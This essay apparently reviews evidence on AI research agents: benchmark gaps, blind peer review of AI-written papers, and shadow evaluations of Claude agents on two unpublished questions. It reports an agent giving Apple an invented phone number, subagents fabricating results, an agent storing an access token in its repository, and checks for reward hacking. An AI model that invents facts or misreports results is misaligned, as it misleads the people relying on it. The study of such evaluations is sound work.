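In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

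Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when graded by the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported problem.

This is good evidence that the test score overstated how many changes were ready to use, but the evidence that it overstated *progress* is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. So the level of the scores supports the coverage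 part of the argument, but the trend gives little support to step 6.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may write tidier code. Each model had only one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do.

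### Accuracy and reliability

An average score also hides whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and measured the consistency of the outcomes as the average, over all tasks, of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that task. An agent that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves every task in four runs out of five also has an accuracy of 80%, but a consistency of only 0.36. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent. With the second, any task might fail.

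Rabanser and colleagues combined this with other measures, including how well agents handle reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether their stated confidence matches their results. They applied the measures to 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Accuracy rose a lot over that time, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely improved on GAIA, which tests general tasks such as finding information on the web. However, the match between stated confidence and actual success improved noticeably in recent models.

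This is closer to what step 6 predicts, because it compares two trends and finds that the one developers usually advertise rose faster. But neither benchmark involves AI research, where some kinds of unreliability are tolerable. A customer service agent that wrongly refuses one refund in five is a nuisance, but a research agent that succeeds once in five attempts can be very useful if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A scoring program can identify the successful attempt when the goal is faster code. In open-ended work, the agent or a person has to judge.

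### How benchmarks understate ability

Many of the same studies also found errors that made agents look worse than they were. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained mistakes, and accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an analysis of coding benchmarks, warns that tests taken from old pull requests can be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular fix rather than every valid one. It is unclear how often this happens, but in the small sample that METR checked, the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 issues.

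The scaffold can affect scores far more. With GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting, Nadgir and colleagues measured 94.9% on the corrected CORE-Bench in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in their own group's older one. With GPT-5.1, a newer version of Codex did much worse than an older version because the agent stopped working sooner. Anyone who saw only the lower scores would have badly underestimated both models. Small budgets per task and obstacles such as CAPTCHAs also lower scores.

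Errors that understate a model's ability in one year can lead to overstating progress in the next, so they don't simply cancel out the errors that inflate scores. If a model scores 51% with a poor scaffold and 95% with a better one, the first score understated what the model could do, and a chart of scores over time would show a 44-point jump with no change in the model. Whether that jump counts as real progress depends on whether the question is about models or whole agents.

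Another objection, this one to step 6, is that skills a model learns on checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that no program can check. Finding the cause of a software bug, for example, involves forming and testing hypotheses, and a model that practices this thousands of times might get better at forming hypotheses in general. The CORE-Bench results show that skill carries over between scientific fields, but not that it carries over from running a study to designing one.

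Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Cambridge, report evidence on both sides of this question. They build agents that edit their own code, keeping the versions that score best, and write that such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". When they kept the evaluation fixed, the search stalled because the good candidates all scored about the same. They then built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator improves along with the agent. The system periodically tests new evaluators and adopts one only if it does better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers.

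This helped with writing research papers, a task that has no simple automatic check. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers on average, compared with 21.8% for a system with a fixed evaluator and about the same search budget. On mathematical proofs, the gains were small and appeared only in the longest runs. In the coding experiments, nine out of ten successful edits changed parts of the program that the coder and the reviewer shared, which suggests that some improvements help with both doing a task and judging it.

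The acceptance rates are hard to interpret, however. Iacob and colleagues found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones, so a system that learns to get papers past such reviewers may not be learning to do better research. Their method also depends on a set of known answers, which limits what the evaluator can learn to recognize. The researchers do show that the boundary between gradable and ungradable work can move. That weakens the argument more as a prediction about future agents than as an account of what current scores leave out.

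### From research ability to self-improvement

Benchmarks could overstate research ability without overstating progress toward RSI. The first would imply the second only if RSI depends on the parts of research that benchmarks leave out, and Kirgis and colleagues treat whether it does as an open question.

In the invented example, the agent completes 11% of whole projects and succeeds at execution 90% of the time. If the next generation of AI depends on agents that can run research projects from start to finish, 11% is the relevant figure, and a benchmark score of 90% seriously exaggerates the agent's ability. If people can supply the hypotheses and judge the results without slowing the work much, or if most improvements come from raising existing scores, the relevant figure is much closer to 90%.

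## What does the post propose measuring instead?

One way to test research ability without a benchmark is to have an AI system write a whole paper and submit it to a conference. Reviewers who don't know who or what wrote the paper judge it like any other submission, so nobody has to reduce good research to something a program can score. Two groups had done this by mid-2025, both with some success. Narayanan and Kapoor did not want to rely on this method, and their alternative keeps the conference's standards but uses different graders.

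### Papers that passed blind review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a broad topic, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes them up. The team, led from the company Sakana AI, submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop received 43 submissions, and its reviewers knew that some might be AI-written but not which ones. Two of the three papers fell short of acceptance. The third scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it, as it had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

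No one edited the papers' text or code, but people selected what to submit. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and the team picked three. The system then worked through each idea several times, and the team submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues disclose this selection and say they wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it could. They put typical acceptance rates at 60–80% for workshops and 20–30% for the main conferences. At the workshop rate, three ordinary submissions would produce about two acceptances.

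The accepted paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network combine familiar pieces in new ways, and found that it mostly didn't. Reviewers liked the clear negative result. But when the team inspected the code, it found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. One of the paper's figures also contradicted its claims. The two reviews that the team published mention neither problem, and one of those reviewers chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

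In May 2025 a system called Zochi met a higher standard when ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main proceedings. The paper was about getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. ACL (2025) reported that it accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, or about one in five. Intology, the company behind Zochi, announced that Zochi was the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of that rank. Kirgis and colleagues note that people took part in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and answering the reviewers' criticisms, so "independently" needs some qualification.

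### What an acceptance is worth

Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and announce only the acceptances. Yamada and colleagues disclosed all three of their submissions, but the review process does not require this. Reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck, so repeated submissions make it easier to get a weak paper accepted.

The organizers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, have measured this luck twice by sending about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, from 2014. One committee accepted 43 of the 166 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. The committees therefore disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%.

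The second experiment, in 2021, covered 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected 50.6%. For comparison, two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on

2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) = 0.351

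or about 35% of them. So the real committees did better than chance, but their disagreement rate was closer to chance than to zero. Many of the disputed papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that a committee had marked as ones that could go the other way, disagreement fell to 16%.

The same data show how repeated submission could exploit this. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of getting past the other. If a developer submitted ten papers of the quality of a random draw from the rejected pile, the chance of at least one acceptance would be

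1 − (1 − 0.149)¹⁰ = 0.80

The 80% is only an illustration, because the rejected papers include some good ones that were unlucky, and a developer's AI-written papers might well be worse. But it shows why readers can learn little from a single announced acceptance unless the developer also says how many papers it submitted.

Of these two problems, undisclosed failures seem more serious than noise, because noise averages out over many submissions. If a developer submitted 100 papers and published every decision, the acceptance rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough for a rough comparison with human authors. However, unpaid volunteers who already have many papers to review would have to write several hundred more reviews.

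Noise also affects acceptances and rejections unequally. Seven years after the 2014 submissions were reviewed, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often they had been cited. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had identified poor papers well but struggled to identify good ones. If that still holds, a rejection is stronger evidence about an AI-written paper's quality than an acceptance is.

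Kirgis and colleagues also argue that rapid growth in submissions has left conferences with less suitable reviewers. There is only weak evidence that this has made decisions more random. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores from ICLR to simulate a second committee's decisions. Estimated disagreement between committees was 20% to 25% from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend, although submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. The estimates may be a little low, because the main version of Huang's method understated disagreement when applied to the 2021 experiment.

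There is better evidence that reviewers don't check much. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that more than 100 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, another language-processing conference, cited works that don't exist. Fortune (2026) reported that the company GPTZero had found 50 invented citations that reviewers had missed in papers under review at ICLR.

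Some reviewers may not be reading the papers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a researcher who suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR 2026. A developer who wants human judgment of an AI-written paper could therefore get AI judgment instead. Iacob and colleagues found that AI judgment can favor AI-written work.

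### How a shadow evaluation works

According to AI as Normal Technology, coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute came up with the idea for shadow evaluations, in which a paper's authors grade an agent's work on their own research question, and the Princeton team refined it. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because it resembles a mechanism behind many forecasts of RSI, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and then judge whether the results are useful.

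**Choosing the paper.** The evaluators need a good paper that is not yet public and whose authors are willing to take part. For the first two tests they used papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas of language models and the other about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data without separate training for each table. The agent could not look up or remember the findings, because they were not on the web or in its training data. A real submission also sets a realistic standard, since people had already turned the question into a conference paper. Neither paper had been accepted, so the team had to rely on its own judgment of their quality.

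The original authors write the agent's brief and try not to hint at promising approaches, so that the agent has to find its own. In the personas brief, the question was whether researchers can break a model's persona down into traits, measure them and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test on a behavior it had not directly trained. In the TabPFN brief, the task was to build an alarm that goes off when the model's accuracy has dropped on new data whose right answers nobody knows yet.

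These briefs gave more direction than "open-ended" might suggest. The personas brief required changes to the weights, which ruled out other ways of steering a model. The TabPFN brief listed four features of such models, with a warning that a detector that ignored them would be "leaving signal on the table". The agent still had to choose its hypotheses, data and measures, and decide when it had an answer, which is much more than PostTrainBench requires. But it didn't have to find a question worth asking, so shadow evaluations, like benchmarks, don't test that part of research.

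The authors also help decide how much time and computing power the question needs, so that an agent doesn't fail only because it lacked resources. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model calls, separate GPU credits, its own computer with full web access, and five days, which the team later extended to six. It had to answer one question from the original paper, not reproduce the whole paper.

**Collecting predictions.** Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The respondents knew how the agent would work but had not seen the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would give the agent's paper at least a weak accept, with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. For a more moderate success, such as a new and defensible answer in a poorly finished paper, the median was 60%. Written predictions make it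 harder to claim afterward that the result was obvious, and the wide range shows that informed people disagreed.

The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The team changed the scaffold only in ways that would help with machine-learning research in general, to avoid tailoring it to these two questions. The agent could delegate work to subagents, keep a research log, and get criticism of its drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent given only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form.

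The team told the agent that it was being evaluated and which form the graders would use. Capable models often recognize a test anyway, and seeing the form let the agent know how its work would be judged. The team also recorded every human intervention so that readers could tell how much of the work was the agent's. The three kinds of intervention were repairing a bug in the scaffold, extending the deadline, and asking for a more readable draft.

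The original authors grade the paper by filling out a review as they would for a leading conference. The form has scores from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence and have to be specific. For example, if they think a paper isn't new, they have to name the earlier work and say where it overlaps.

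This step addresses the main weakness of conference review, because the graders have spent months on the same question and don't need to guess whether a method is sensible. In the first two tests, they gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. However, the review is no longer blind, because the graders know that an agent wrote the paper. They may also prefer their own approach.

A low grade shows that a paper is bad but not how the agent came to write it, so the team spent more than a hundred hours examining records of what the agents did. They looked for the decisions that led to the result and for signs of cheating. Such a review can never be complete because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the records of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too many for people to read them all closely.

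Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, the survey answers, the agents' code and the logs so that others could check judgments that involve a lot of discretion. One of the two original papers was still unpublished at the time, and for that question they held back the detailed logs and the agent's paper. Publishing everything lets outsiders check the test, but it also gives future models a chance to learn the answers.

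Ahmed and colleagues arrived at a similar design at about the same time. They had agents write full papers in the natural sciences and asked experts to compare these with the originals, according to Kirgis and colleagues. But the originals were already public, and the experts had not written them.

The table compares the three ways of testing AI research ability.

| | Benchmark | Blind review | Shadow evaluation |
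|---|---|---|---|
| Openness of the task | Designers set the goal and the score | The system can propose its own question | Authors set the question, and the agent chooses hypotheses and evidence |
| Contamination | The tasks, or similar ones, may be in the training data | Low if the paper is really new, but reviewers may miss copied ideas | Low until the original paper or the test materials become public |
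| Grader's expertise | A program or model applies the designers' criteria | Varies, and some reviewers don't know the subject well | Graders have spent months on the same question |
| Sample size | Often dozens of tasks or more | Three papers for AI Scientist-v2, and unknown if developers hide failures | Two papers in the first round |
| Cost | Often a few dollars in model fees per task | Cheap for the developer, with the work falling on volunteer reviewers | Up to $3,000 in model fees per run, plus GPUs and days of expert time |
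| Repeatability | Anyone can rerun the same tasks | A second committee may decide differently | The method is repeatable, but each question stays fresh only for a while |

Blind review can be the most open-ended of the three. AI Scientist-v2 came up with its own research questions within the workshop's theme, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations received theirs in a detailed brief. If a developer let a system choose its own questions and disclosed every submission, the results would show how well the system does with questions it chose itself, which a shadow evaluation can't show.

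### Open-world evaluations and CRUX

The shadow evaluations are a kind of open-world evaluation, for which Kapoor and colleagues give five loose criteria:

- The agent works in a real setting rather than a sealed test environment.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is one task, or a small number of them.
- People may step in when the agent gets stuck on something incidental.
- The evaluators rely mainly on close reading of the logs, not on an average score.

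A test doesn't have to meet all five. Nicholas Carlini's test, in which Claude agents built a C compiler, counts even though the agents worked in a sealed environment, because it was a single long task that people assessed in detail. Kapoor and colleagues list ten such evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026. In one, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. In another, it played Pokémon Red and stayed stuck in one place for nearly 80 hours. Narayanan told Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance that many teams had started running such tests at about the same time, which he took as a sign of "pent-up demand" for new methods.

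CRUX, the project behind the shadow evaluations, began with the iPhone app. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, took 45 minutes and about $25 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it for review. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent spent most of the remaining $975 or so checking the review status every five minutes. Partway through, without anyone suggesting it, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

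People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or flaws in the test's setup. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent already had the login details it could not find. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which the team discovered only when it reviewed the logs. The finished app has a sound switch that doesn't work. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown any of this, or the point about cost, which mattered to the team because spammers might use agents in the same way. The team warned Apple four weeks before it published the results.

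The app test had a clear outcome, because Apple either publishes an app or it doesn't. The shadow evaluations have no equivalent, so they depend much more on the graders. Kapoor and colleagues designed open-world evaluations to find the most that agents can do and to give early warning of it, and one success is enough for that. One failure is weaker evidence, because a different model, scaffold or attempt might have succeeded. The claim that agents "can't yet" do open-ended research therefore needs more runs to support it than the claim that an agent can publish an app.

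### What else the post wants tracked

The AI as Normal Technology post names three further things to watch. One is how far AI progress can go through hill-climbing alone. Narayanan and Kapoor say they will follow this closely, but they don't propose a way to measure it. A good measure would show how much of each new model's improvement came from agents raising known scores. AI companies publish little about that. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the model's work on post-training a smaller model.

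Another question in the post is how quickly better training and scaffolds will overcome the agents' present limits, such as poor judgment. For this question, the post gives a concrete plan to run shadow evaluations regularly. Kirgis and colleagues intended to use more papers and test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

Measuring a trend this way will be difficult because each round needs new questions and new graders, so a higher score could mean a better agent, an easier question or a more generous grader. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that open-world evaluations are poor at comparing agents, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. Running an older agent alongside the new one on every new question would help, but it would require another run and another expert review each time.

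Finally, the post proposes looking for bottlenecks that would remain even if agents became good at open-ended research. Candidates include a shortage of computing power and the need to collect data from real-world experiments. Others may be impossible to list in advance, because nobody notices a bottleneck until it starts to slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of energy supplies for data centers, whose importance became clear only after companies had begun investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Such bottlenecks could greatly limit how much agents speed up research. If agents did half of the work of AI research a hundred times faster and the other half proceeded at the same speed as before, the whole would still take slightly more than half as long.

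## What happened when agents were given two unpublished research questions?

Each agent ran many experiments and wrote a complete paper, but neither made much progress on its question, and the researchers who had set the questions rejected both papers. The logs show that both projects went wrong within hours and that neither agent used its remaining days well.

### The two questions

A language model's persona is the set of character traits it shows in its answers, such as cheerfulness, caution or eagerness to please. Developers want to control it because it can affect how the model behaves in situations they never trained it for, including whether it cheats on tasks. They can describe a persona in the prompt, but the effect may fade as a conversation goes on. They can also adjust the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, but this can be unreliable. Full retraining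 is expensive. The persona agent had to find out whether small changes to the model's weights could turn each trait up or down separately.

The human researchers' own answer, *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026), is now public. The team trained ten adapters, which are small sets of changes that a developer can add to a model's weights. Each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) had one adapter to strengthen it and another to weaken it. The team could scale an adapter's effect, reverse it by flipping the sign of the changes, or add two adapters to shift two traits at once.

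The dials were not fully independent, but they were useful. Strengthening agreeableness made a model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, but also made it refuse harmless requests. When Baines and colleagues strengthened conscientiousness as well, the model still resisted more jailbreaks and refused few extra harmless requests.

The other question was about TabPFN, the model that makes predictions from tables. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans, including which borrowers repaid, and wants predictions for 200 new applicants. With most methods, it would first train a model on the past loans. With TabPFN, it supplies both tables together and gets predictions straight away, because TabPFN has already learned from artificial tables how to pick up the patterns in a new one. The software still has a step for supplying "training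 data", but Mindful Modeler's *The rise of tabular foundation models* explains that "no training happens here".

Its predictions can get worse when the new applicants differ from the old ones. *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* reports that TabPFN often leans too heavily toward the most common outcome in the past records, which causes errors if the mix of outcomes changes. The bank might not notice for years, because nobody knows yet which of the new applicants will repay.

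The TabPFN agent had to design an alarm for this situation. It could use the old records, the new applicants' details and the model's inner workings. The alarm had to go off when accuracy had dropped but stay quiet when the applicants had changed in harmless ways, because people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is always ringing. It also had to rely on a feature specific to models like TabPFN, so that it would work worse, or not at all, on an ordinary model.

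### How the team ran the tests

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw with extra-high reasoning and an original deadline of 120 hours. Besides the $3,000 in API credit, each had a GPU rental budget of $500 for the persona project or $100 for TabPFN. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any point.

Kirgis and colleagues had already tried each question once with the model's reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature, settled on an approach too soon and handed in papers so hard to read that the team didn't send them to the original authors. For the main runs, the team turned reasoning on and required each agent to explore for 48 hours before it started writing, unless a subagent acting as a critic decided that it had explored enough.

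In the three interventions, the team repaired a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for more readable papers. At the original deadline, both agents had drafts that their own reviewing subagent rated "weak reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. The team wanted to see the best the agents could do, so it gave them the extra time.

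People also set up the agents' code repositories and supplied login details, but nobody suggested what to study or how.

### The grades

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the persona paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. On the 1-to-4 scales, 1 means poor and 3 means good.

| | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
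| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

The persona agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained models to show each trait and treated the resulting change in the weights as a direction. Directions from repeated training on the same trait were more similar than directions from different traits. Africa thought the question was useful and the approach fairly new, which is why the originality score was 3.

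Africa objected mainly to the choices behind the experiments. The agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand, and its results did not hold up when it expanded to ten. It mostly measured a trait by counting words from a list of vocabulary typical of that trait. A model trained on formal text may therefore use more formal words because it has picked up only the vocabulary. The agent also found that changing the weights was no better than steering the activations when both methods had the same capacity, so Africa wondered what changing the weights was for.

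Africa also wanted another control, a model trained on ordinary instructions, to show how much any training would change the persona. The human researchers' results suggest that this control matters. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter meant to leave all five traits alone, but it still changed how often the model apologized for mistakes it hadn't made, almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

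The TabPFN agent never built the alarm. Its paper instead argued that such an alarm could not work. One of its two reasons was that no method could detect a change in who repays if the applicants' details looked the same as before. But this limit isn't specific to TabPFN. It applies to any alarm that has no data on who has repaid, because the information it receives would not change.

The other reason was that signals from inside the model gave no advantage in detecting other kinds of change. Nguyen had worked on the same problem and agreed that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but objected to concluding from a few failed signals that none could work, calling this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

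The agent did offer a simpler test that used only the model's predictions. On artificial changes to the data, the test beat two published detectors, with an AUROC of 0.76, meaning it gave a harmful change a higher alarm score than a harmless one 76% of the time. On real changes, its AUROC fell to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the agent did not compare it with the published detectors there. Nguyen thought the test repeated one of two earlier methods but could not tell from the paper which one.

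Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read, even after the rewrite. Africa described the prose as "dense and heavily hedged", and Nguyen could not separate the important points from irrelevant engineering details.

The exact scores warrant some caution. Both reviewers coauthored the study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also coauthored the original TabPFN paper. In an aside marked as unsuitable for a real review, Africa complained that the persona agent had missed the point of the human paper, which included a search for traits that nobody had defined in advance. The brief did not ask for such a search, so the complaint looks like the preference for one's own approach that Kirgis and colleagues warn about.

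The rejections seem fairly reliable, because the agents' own reviewing subagents made many of the same criticisms after seeing only the finished papers. A more generous human reviewer might have given the persona paper a 3, but neither paper seems likely to have received a 4, the lowest score that counts as an acceptance.

### What the agents did well

The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. They read widely, rented and managed GPUs, ran and repeated experiments, sent drafts to outside reviewing tools and collected the replies by email. When four of the TabPFN agent's rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the problem. The bug in OpenClaw was the only technical obstacle the agents could not get past.

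This surprised the researchers, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) ("Forget it, AI can't do your research for you yet"), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*. It also surprised most of the twelve collaborators who had made predictions before the runs:

| Outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least a weak accept from the original authors | Median probability 30% | Neither paper got one |
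| A new and defensible answer, or one that impresses the reviewer | Median probability 60% | Minor findings, but no real answer to either question |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take | 10 of 12 said yes, 2 said it depends | Both agents took them |
| A loop of errors that the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | Neither agent got stuck |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no evidence of it |
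| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers ran over the page limit |
| Invented results | 6 of 11 expected them | Subagents did this, but the main agents caught it |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 expected one | None |

The collaborators were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty, and somewhat too optimistic about their research. Seven of the twelve had also predicted that if an agent failed, it would be mainly because it lacked creativity and judgment. Kirgis and colleagues later reached much the same conclusion, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because many of the people who made the predictions also commented on the interpretation of the results, and one of them, Africa, graded a paper.

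Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to the human researchers' initial ideas, which suggests that the agents understood the questions. The agents' literature reviews also impressed the reviewers, but little of that reading appeared in the final papers. The persona agent cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the human paper, and the TabPFN agent cited 36, compared with 69.

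The most interesting finding came from the persona run. It concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly in general. The agent trained a model only on the *style* of such answers and found that the bad behavior did not spread. Africa counted this finding as a strength because no published paper seemed to have reported it.

That finding might not hold in a better experiment, however. Emergent misalignment is difficult to produce even on purpose, and Africa suspected that it never appeared largely because the agent's homemade training sets were small. The agent's own reviewer was concerned instead that a model trained on a harmless tone would, almost by definition, show no harmful actions.

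The team checked the agents' code and the raw records of their calls to the model for reward hacking, which it defined as hiding or misrepresenting evidence to support a more impressive conclusion. It found none. Subagents invented or misrepresented a result five times, but each time the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem before the final draft. One agent stored an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

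Both agents moved from exciting claims to dull ones as the evidence came in. Some coauthors saw this as similar to reward hacking, since retreating to a negative result is an easy way to finish a paper. Kirgis and colleagues disagree because the agents did not deceive anyone. Their definition of reward hacking is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an agent that lowers its goal until an honest paper can meet it.

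### How the TabPFN agent gave up on its alarm

The TabPFN agent came up with six approaches and started with the most ambitious one. It tested each in a small experiment, mostly on data it had altered. By hour 14 it had rejected all six. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never tried a seventh.

The trouble with small experiments is that they often miss effects that are really there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting an idea that works. An agent that drops every idea after one failed experiment will then throw away 70% of its good ideas. If two of the six approaches were good, the chance of rejecting both would be

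0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

or about half. Six quick failures are therefore weak evidence that nothing works.

In this case, though, the agent may have been right to reject the signals it tested, since in Nguyen's experience they don't work. If so, its mistake was to stop looking for others. Kirgis and colleagues put more emphasis on how quickly the agent rejected its ideas, but a larger experiment on the same signals might only have confirmed the failures.

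The exploration rule delayed the agent's writing. The critic rejected its first two requests to move on and approved a later one on the second day. But the agent didn't change its basic approach during the extra time, and it committed to its negative finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

It then went through ten rounds of review and revision. In one check, the agent repeated its experiments on a second model for tables, and the new results seemed to contradict its negative finding. The agent rechecked the statistics and found an error, after which the finding stood. This was careful work, but the agent had dropped its six ideas on much weaker evidence.

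The agent declared the paper finished with three and a half hours left. The team granted the extension about two and a half hours later, and the agent submitted its final version two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer still rated the paper a weak reject.

### How the persona agent narrowed its question

The persona agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. It tried one method, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two without testing them. The critic approved the exploration on the first request, and the agent settled on its method after about five hours.

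The agent set out to show that traits it trained into a model's weights would carry over to behavior it had not trained. An early test found no such effect, so the agent switched to claiming that the traits do not carry over. It then used much more computing power to repeat the negative result on several sizes of the Qwen model and on Llama 3.

When its reviewer gave the draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. One compared the agent's method with a rival way of steering the model, using the same training budget for both. The result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent reported this honestly and revised the paper around it, but did not go back to the two methods it had skipped.

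During the 24-hour extension, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs, but the method clearly failed. This was the closest either agent came to a fresh start.

The published accounts give different times for these early retreats because they refer to different events. Kirgis and colleagues write in their introduction that both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. The AI as Normal Technology post says this happened "within the first day", which is less precise but consistent. The fourteen-hour figure applies only to the TabPFN agent, which had rejected all six approaches by then.

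### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues trace the poor results to five failure modes: weak judgment about what good research requires, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift.

The agents showed weak judgment most clearly in their choice of data. The persona agent wrote its own small training sets. The TabPFN agent used real tables but mostly changed them artificially, although tables with real changes were publicly available. It used tables with real changes only in its last set of experiments, to support a conclusion it had already reached. A conference reviewer would probably object to either choice, however well the agent ran the experiments.

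The agents also gave too much weight to favorable reviews of their work. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts of both papers, and both agents mentioned the favorable reviews in their final reports. Reviews from the other tools were much less positive, and one included the comment that "the draft reads as a converted internal document".

Their own reviewing subagents were stricter and never recommended acceptance. The persona paper scored 3 out of 10 and then 4 three times, while the TabPFN paper scored 4 in all ten rounds. These scores were still kinder than the human ones, since a 4 counted as a weak reject. But the last of these reviews contained many of the humans' criticisms:

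| Issue | Human reviewer | Agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona: choice of traits | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Persona: measurement | Counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| TabPFN: main conclusion | A few failed signals don't rule out all signals | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
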